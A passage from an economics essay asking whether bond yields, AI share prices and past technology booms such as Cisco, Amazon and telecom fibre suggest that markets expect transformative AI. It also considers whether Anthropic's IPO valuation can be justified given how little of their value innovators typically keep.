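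But much of that rise has other explanations. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates, not expected inflation, which fits faster growth but also tighter monetary policy. In three models described in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), higher expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase. Governments and AI companies are also selling more bonds, according to Robertson, and Halperin gives the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates whether or not they prove useful, so even a large rise in real rates would be ambiguous evidence of an AI boom.

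Companies' spending points to higher expectations for growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate the growth that would justify the capital expenditure of the largest American technology companies. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that even in a scenario well short of transformation, the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of the US economy by 2030. Wachter and Wachter's model produces only a moderate rise in interest rates, partly because people save more when they are unsure whether a boom will come. The executives who approve this spending may be more optimistic than bond investors. They may also be spending because they fear losing customers to a rival that builds more.

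### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of real rates depends on many things besides AI, so some economists look at how yields change when there is news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

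If investors took these releases as signs of explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After adjusting for the number of bonds they examined, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4% for the 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13% for 30 days. A second test, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence from all 30 releases together is therefore suggestive but fairly weak.

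The result is stronger when they separate good news from bad using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when a "general" AI will arrive. The predicted date moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that moved the date closer, with probabilities of 0.7% and 4% on the first test. Dropping any one release made little difference. Dropping two or three didn't change the result's direction, but for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant.

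It is unclear why yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders get early access to new models, but it isn't obvious that enough bond traders learned of each one to move the market. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would also add up to three points, yet real yields rose between 2022 and 2026. The periods around releases overlap, so this sum exaggerates the total fall, but other news must still have pushed yields up by more than AI releases pushed them down.

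### What a fall in yields could mean

In the simplest model, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or 1.47 points for all 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. An earlier version of the paper, covering only releases in 2023 and 2024, emphasised this interpretation, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No".

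It would be strange if impressive new models had convinced investors that the economy would grow 1.47 percentage points a year more slowly, a drop equal to most of America's normal growth per person. Andrews and Farboodi find the estimates surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is Maresca's second model, in which the buyers of safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer. In another, by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI makes wealthy shareholders richer, and they save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down.

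Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good AI news makes US government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points. In the three days around 17 model releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points. By their estimate, each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points to explain that fall. The fall is therefore consistent with either a small improvement in growth prospects or a much larger deterioration.

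Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this explanation. If government debt had become safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but it mostly didn't. The bond manager PIMCO accepts part of both arguments. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may lower real rates for some years by increasing saving and improving public finances, even if it eventually raises growth.

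Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also examines releases of open models. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, while closed models concentrate them among a few companies' shareholders. If so, the average effect of AI progress on yields is smaller than the study of only closed models suggests.

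Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in share prices around model releases, either for the S&P 500 or for Nvidia. The best-known reaction to a single model is Nvidia's fall of about 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek had apparently trained a strong model with far less computing power than its American rivals used, and investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. Cheaper AI should help the wider economy, but here it reduced the value of the most valuable AI company. Although this was a single event and Nvidia's shares later recovered, it shows that an AI company's share price can fall because AI has improved faster than expected.

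### AI shares as insurance

If AI did take most people's jobs, AI companies might be among the few whose profits soared. An office worker who owned shares in them would lose a salary but gain on the shares. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that investors pay extra for AI shares because of this protection, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. AI agents wrote most of the paper from a specification by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. His preface points out that one of the later results is wrong as stated, but the error doesn't affect the argument about share prices described here.

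In the model, AI's abilities have a small chance each year of making a jump that raises total output by 50%. The typical household's share of output then halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. Households can't buy shares in private AI companies, so listed AI shares are their only protection.

| Yearly chance of the jump | Price-to-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-to-dividend ratio, other shares |
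|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A 1% yearly chance of such a jump is enough to make the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares twice that of other shares. If a fifth of these jumps caused extinction, the ratio for AI shares would fall from 26.5 to 20.5, because investors who don't survive can't benefit from the insurance those shares provide.

Shares with high prices of this kind can have low average returns. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in a year, or $320 if the jump happens, and the chance of the jump is 1%. Its average value is $102.20. In Chen's model, a household values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much after its consumption falls by a quarter. Ignoring interest, the household would therefore pay about $106.80 for the share today, and the share's average return would be about 4 percentage points lower than a safe bond's. Buyers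 would lose a little money in most years, as they do on fire insurance.

AI shares could therefore be expensive because investors expect large profits, or because they fear losing their jobs and will accept poor returns for protection. Chen's model predicts that the premium would mostly disappear if households could also buy shares in private AI companies. Anthropic's flotation is a small step towards that.

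The technology sector's discount in late 2026 makes the insurance premium hard to detect. The premium may still exist but be outweighed by investors' worries about debt and overbuilding. The protection is also uncertain, since a government facing mass unemployment might tax AI profits heavily just when shareholders were counting on them.

### Could investors miss a transformation?

In their original 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low long-term real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly wrong. They favoured taking the market seriously, because prices combine the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are mistaken. Anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price towards the truth. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that markets are a form of artificial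 intelligence and are pretty good at predicting the future.

Share prices might not reflect an expected transformation, though, because listed companies could keep little of the value that AI creates. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion of value a year. If competition passes 90% of it on to customers, the government takes half of the rest, and unlisted companies earn 30% of what remains, listed companies keep $350 billion a year. That is less than twice the $195 billion that Anthropic alone would need to justify its offer price. Writing in 2023, Chow and colleagues also mention that a government might nationalise a company with truly transformative AI, and that OpenAI had committed to a cap on profits.

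These problems don't affect interest rates, but betting on rates is difficult too. Someone who expects a transformation can bet on higher rates by borrowing and selling a 30-year inflation-linked bond. If the bond makes a single payment at maturity, a rise in the real yield from 2.75% to 5.75% would cut its price by about 58%. But if the yield first fell to 1.75%, the price would rise by 34%, and the trader might have to close the bet at a loss before yields rose. A fund manager whose clients review results every year would find it hard to hold such a position for a decade.

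The reward might also come too late to be useful. If the transformation brings abundance, the winner of the bet will have little use for the money, and if it brings extinction, none at all. The bet is worth making only if other investors change their minds well before the transformation, leaving the trader time to take the profit and spend it. Investors who privately expect a transformation might therefore do little to move prices.

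People who work at AI labs back their beliefs with money mostly by building companies. Halperin puts these investments at tens of billions of dollars, while US government debt has a market value of about $32 trillion. Even if they bet their entire investment on higher interest rates, their trades would be too small compared with the market to raise rates much unless other investors found their reasons convincing.

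Long-term investors can still affect prices. Halperin points out that the average payment to a shareholder, weighted by its value, is 10 or 20 years away, so share prices already depend on distant events. A pension fund that forecasts rapid growth can also act on it without making a risky bet, by buying fewer long-term bonds, which would raise their yields. If many large funds expected explosive growth, real rates would probably rise well before it arrived. But investors have never had to price growth of 30% a year, so their success at predicting ordinary growth is limited evidence that they would recognise explosive growth in time.

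## Did high multiples predict long-run success in earlier technology booms?

In earlier technology booms, investors also expected many years of fast profit growth, and some of the companies grew as hoped. But investors who buy shares at the peak of a boom can lose money even if the company succeeds.

### How often does fast growth last?

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok measured how fast American companies grew between 1951 and 1998. At the end of each year they took every listed company with suitable accounts, about 2,900 on average, and followed its sales and profit per share for up to ten years. They assumed that shareholders reinvested their dividends, which adds about 2.5 percentage points a year to the typical company's growth. Large companies in the table are the top fifth by market capitalisation.

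| Yearly growth over ten years | Median company | Fastest 10% grew at least | Fastest 2% grew at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, all companies | 10.2% | 18.0% | 27.6% |
| Profit, all companies | 9.7% | 20.4% | 33.4% |
| Sales, large companies | 10.7% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Profit, large companies | 9.3% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

These figures overstate how well the companies did, because only those that survived for ten years have a ten-year growth rate. On average, 1,265 of the 2,900 survived that long.

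Steady growth was rare too. The three economists counted the companies whose profit grew faster than the median company's five years in a row. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% would manage it, and 3.0% did. Sales growth was more persistent, with 6.3% of companies passing the same test. Among technology and drug companies, 8.5% passed it for sales but only 4.1% for profit. A company can keep increasing its sales by cutting prices, for example, but that reduces its margin. Anthropic's rapid sales growth is therefore better evidence of future sales than of future profit.

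In the earlier calculation, Anthropic's revenue had to grow 36% a year for ten years to justify a price of $1.5 trillion, or 28% a year if we start from the third quarter's pace. Only about 2% of the companies in the study grew their sales by 28% a year. But the study ends before the rise of the internet giants, so the next table compares Anthropic with three of them, starting when each had about as much revenue as Anthropic has now.

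| | Starting revenue | Revenue ten years later | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2010 | $34bn | $386bn | 27% |
| Apple, 2008 | $37bn | $266bn | 22% |
| Alphabet (then Google), 2011 | $38bn | $258bn | 21% |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | $35bn | $778bn needed | 36% |

Nvidia has since grown faster than any of these three. Its revenue rose eightfold in three years, from $27 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $215.9 billion. So growth on this scale is possible, but Anthropic's revenue would have to rise 22-fold.

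Investors have also been poor at picking fast growers. Chan and colleagues found that analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic and that valuation ratios did little to predict which companies' profits would grow. At the end of 1999, companies priced at around 100 times forecast profit made up 11.9% of the American market's value. If such a company's multiple fell to 20 over ten years, its profit had to grow 29.2% a year to give shareholders a 10% annual return, and only about one company in twenty had grown that fast.

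### Do starting P/Es predict returns?

For the market as a whole, P/Es predict returns poorly over one year and somewhat better over ten. In *Forecasting Stock Returns* (2012), Joseph Davis, Roger Aliaga-Díaz and Charles Thomas of the fund manager Vanguard studied American shares from 1926 onwards. The starting P/E accounted for about 40% of the variation in ten-year returns after inflation, but very little of the variation in one-year returns.

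A falling multiple takes time to hurt returns. If the market's P/E drops from 30 to 20 over ten years, share prices grow about 4 percentage points a year more slowly than profit. In any single year, though, the P/E could just as easily rise from 30 to 36, which would give shareholders a 20% gain even if profit stayed flat. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. Investors in the S&P 500 doubled their money over the next three years. Those who bought at the end of 1999 then lost about 1% a year for ten years, even with dividends.

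The ten-year result is also less certain than it sounds, because the Vanguard data contain only eight separate decades. Sixty percent of the variation was unrelated to the starting P/E.

Expensive individual shares have a poor average record as well. In *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?*, Huafeng Chen (2017) found that shares with high prices relative to book value had lower returns than cheap ones, and that the cash flows of the expensive companies didn't grow substantially faster. Buyers seem to have paid for growth that didn't come, on average. But the pattern isn't dependable, and for much of the 2010s expensive technology shares did far better than cheap ones.

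### The most expensive flotations

Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) covers 9,253 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024, whose shares rose by an average of 18.9% on their first day. Anthropic's 17% rise was close to that average. However, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company gave up a record dollar amount by pricing its shares below their first close, about $20 billion including the private placement.

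Investors who buy IPO shares at the end of the first day of trading usually do worse than the market. In Ritter's May 2025 long-run tables, they trailed it by an average of 20.2 percentage points over three years. But most of the shortfall came from small companies. Companies with sales of at least $100 million trailed by only 2.8 points, and those with sales of at least $1 billion by 1.8. Among companies with sales above $100 million, unprofitable ones did no worse against the market than profitable ones. Judged on size and profit alone, Anthropic's record-breaking IPO would give little cause for concern.

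Its price is more worrying. Only 14 of 4,110 IPOs had a price-to-sales ratio above 40. Their shares rose 35.4% on the first day, but 12 of the 14 then trailed the market, according to Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026). The average shortfall over three years was 15.4 points.

The 4,110 IPOs are probably those of companies with sales of at least $100 million, of which Ritter's 2025 tables list 4,044. Currency calls them "large IPOs". Shao describes them as all the IPOs of the period, but they can't be, because Ritter's full sample is more than twice as large. Ritter's January 2026 tables also show that 183 technology companies backed by venture capital went public in 2000 at a median of 41.4 times sales, so about 90 companies passed the threshold in that year.

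The starting price for the returns is also unclear. Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, says in a note that the returns start from the first day's close. But Currency reports that every cheaper group beat the market. That is impossible if large companies as a whole trailed the market by 2.8 points from that close, because the remaining 14 companies are too few to pull down the average for all 4,000. The 15.4 points therefore probably apply to investors who bought at the offer price, and later buyers did worse.

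If the market gained 30% over three years and Anthropic's return from its $83 offer price was 15.4 percentage points lower, the shares would be worth about $95. A buyer at the offer price would have gained 15%, a buyer at the first close would have lost 2%, and a buyer at the 3 December close of about $121 would have lost 21%.

Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* also uses Ritter's data but puts the shortfall for companies above 40 times sales at 58.5 percentage points. These companies rose 93.6% on their first day, so they must be a different group. They probably include companies that passed 40 times sales only because of that rise.

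Fourteen cases prove very little, because three-year returns on new shares vary enormously. If they typically differ from the average by 100 percentage points, chance alone could easily move the average of 14 companies by 27 points in either direction, which is more than the shortfall. If just one company had done 216 points better, there would have been no shortfall. The count of 12 out of 14 trailing the market is also less convincing than it looks, because most new shares trail the market while a few big winners raise the average. If each company had an even chance of trailing, 12 or more would do so less than 1% of the time, but if the usual chance is 65%, that rises to about 8%.

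Anthropic may not belong with the 14. Ritter's price-to-sales tables leave out employees' options and other shares that haven't been issued yet. By that count, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares, and its offer price was about 32 times sales rather than 42. The multiple passed 40 only as the share price rose, and was about 46 on 3 December.

Avantis Investors' *Beyond the Hype* (2026) reports that new shares of all kinds have trailed those of similar listed companies by about 2% a year over five years, and suggests that low profitability is part of the reason. Some investors also blame the end of lock-ups. Ritter told Tully that an unusually large number of Anthropic's shares had no lock-up, so this may matter less for Anthropic.

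The famous successes took time, and they started small. Apple's shares trailed the market for their first 22 years, Ritter told Schwab. Google was worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004, and its parent Alphabet is now worth more than $4 trillion, over 140 times as much. The same percentage gain from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth more than $200 trillion, about twice the world's yearly output. Anthropic's private investors have already had the kind of gain that Google's first public shareholders had.

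### Cisco and Amazon

Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Amazon had one of the highest P/Es of any large company for much of the 2010s. The table gives prices and profits per share adjusted for later share splits. Cisco's profits are for the fiscal years to July 2000 and July 2025.

| | Share price | Profit per share | P/E | Price-to-sales |
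|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | $80.06 | $0.36 | 222 | 29 |
| Cisco, December 2025 | $80.25 | $2.55 | 31 | 5.6 |
| Amazon, end of 2013 | $19.94 | $0.03 | 676 | 2.5 |
| Amazon, end of 2023 | $151.94 | $2.90 | 52 | 2.7 |

Cisco's profit per share rose about sevenfold in 25 years, but its P/E fell to a seventh of its starting level, so the share price ended where it began. Including dividends of about $16 a share, shareholders earned less than 1% a year before inflation.

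In the ten years to July 2010, Cisco's profit per share grew 14% a year, faster than at roughly 70% of the companies in Chan and colleagues' study, but its shares fell about 70% from their peak, to $23. Investors who bought in March 2000 were right that the internet would need far more of Cisco's equipment. But to earn 10% a year with a final P/E of 20, they needed profit to grow 40% a year for ten years, almost three times the actual rate.

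Amazon's P/E of 676 was high mainly because the company kept less than half a cent of each dollar of sales as profit. It charged low prices and spent heavily on warehouses and computing. At 2.5 times sales, the shares weren't especially expensive. If Amazon had kept 5 cents of each dollar, its P/E would have been 49. Over the next ten years its sales and margin both rose, and the share price increased more than sevenfold.

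Amazon was also expensive in December 1999, when it traded at about 22 times that year's revenue. Its shares then lost more than 90% of their value and didn't recover until 2009. Investors who bought at the 1999 peak had about 28 times their money by the end of 2023, but they had to hold their shares through that fall without knowing whether Amazon would survive.

Amazon succeeded, but many similar companies did not, such as the online grocer Webvan and the pet shop Pets.com. An investor who put equal sums into Amazon and 27 companies that went bankrupt would only have broken even by the end of 2023. Amazon shows that a very high P/E can be justified, but people cite it because it succeeded.

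Anthropic's price-to-sales ratio is closer to Cisco's in 2000 than to Amazon's in 2013. Its revenue is growing much faster than Cisco's, which rose 55% in the year to July 2000, so its higher ratio doesn't necessarily make it a worse bet. But Anthropic can't justify its price by earning an ordinary retailer's margin on its existing sales, as Amazon did in 2013.

### When the technology wins and its builders lose

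Many of Cisco's customers were telephone and network companies that borrowed to lay optical fibre in the late 1990s. Executives often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the executives' rate, but only eightfold if it doubled every year.

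Engineers were meanwhile learning to send more colours of light down each fibre, which raised the capacity of cables already in the ground. Supply grew much faster than demand, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing, a network builder once worth more than $40 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, went bankrupt that July. It was the largest American bankruptcy at the time.

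Traffic kept growing throughout, but falling prices could still wipe out a network company's profit. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, running costs of 30 and interest of 50, which leaves 20. Over two years its traffic quadruples, the price of carrying it falls 80%, and its costs stay the same. Revenue drops to 80 and the company has nothing left, even before depreciation on its cables. The gains went to households and to companies such as YouTube and Netflix, which could later send video cheaply over networks that others had paid for.

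Neoclouds borrow in a similar way, but demand for their product is stronger. Much of the fibre lay unused in 2002, while AI operators have sold most of their capacity in advance. If demand did fall short, however, less could be salvaged, because AI chips lose much of their earning power within a few years, whereas fibre bought from a bankrupt company could be used for decades.

### How much of the gain do innovators keep?

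The economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies introducing new technology kept about 2.2% of the value it created, and that nearly all the rest went to customers as lower prices. His paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) compared productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 with profits above the ordinary return on capital.

Two estimates produce this figure. Innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain from a new technology, and competition then erodes that share by about 20% a year. If the gain itself lasts forever and d is the discount rate, the share of its present value that innovators keep is

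Share kept = initial share × d / (d + yearly erosion)

At a discount rate of 9%, that is 7% × 9/29, or 2.2%. The next table shows the result for other values.

| Initial share of the gain | Erodes 5% a year | Erodes 20% a year | Erodes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 25.7% | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Anthropic needs a yearly profit of about $195 billion in ten years to justify its offer price. If it kept 2.2% of the value its models created, the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators, that value would have to be $8.9 trillion a year, almost a tenth of today's world output. This rough comparison probably overstates the value required, because the $195 billion includes the ordinary return on capital and Nordhaus's estimate excludes it. His estimate is also an average for the whole economy, including many improvements that anyone could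 copy. Microsoft and Google kept far more of the value of their best products for decades.

### Should AI labs expect to keep more?

Price competition can quickly shrink a lab's share of the value its models create. Suppose a model does work that would otherwise cost a customer $100, and running it costs the lab $10. A lab with no serious rival might charge $50 and keep $40 of the $90 gain. If a rival offers an equally good model for $15, the lab has to match that price and keeps only $5, while the customer gets the other $85. Open models push prices down because any cloud company can run them without paying to train them.

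Customers also move to new models within months, so the profit from any one model falls much faster than 20% a year. Anthropic's high gross margin suggests that its initial share is large, but it has to spend much of that gross profit on training replacement models.

The labs benefit from scale. If a competitive model costs $20 billion a year to develop, and serving customers takes half of revenue, a lab needs $40 billion of revenue to break even. Few companies can reach that, so customers may have only a handful of suppliers. But having few suppliers doesn't guarantee high prices. Only three companies make most of the world's memory chips, and they have repeatedly cut one another's profits by building too much capacity.

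Scarce compute also protects prices for a while, because a rival without spare chips can't serve the customers it wins by charging less. The benefit goes mainly to whoever owns the capacity. A lab that signed long contracts before prices rose gains from the shortage, while one that must buy at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, passes much of the gain to its suppliers. The advantage ends when enough data centres open, just as fibre owners lost theirs when supply caught up.

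A lasting technical lead would help the labs most. Being first often brings in revenue, and Hutcheson gave Shao the examples of ChatGPT and Claude Code. If the best model also speeds up research on the next one, the leader could pull further ahead, which few of the innovators in Nordhaus's data could do. But AI tools could speed up the followers' research too, and followers can learn from what the leader has shown to be possible.

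The table suggests that the length of a lab's lead matters about as much as its initial share of the gain. A lab that starts with 20% of the gain and loses 5% of that share a year keeps slightly more than one that starts with 40% and loses 20% a year. If AI added $10 trillion of value a year, Nordhaus's average of 2.2% would come to $220 billion, roughly what Anthropic alone needs, leaving almost nothing for OpenAI, Google or the chip makers. At 12.9%, innovators would share $1.29 trillion.
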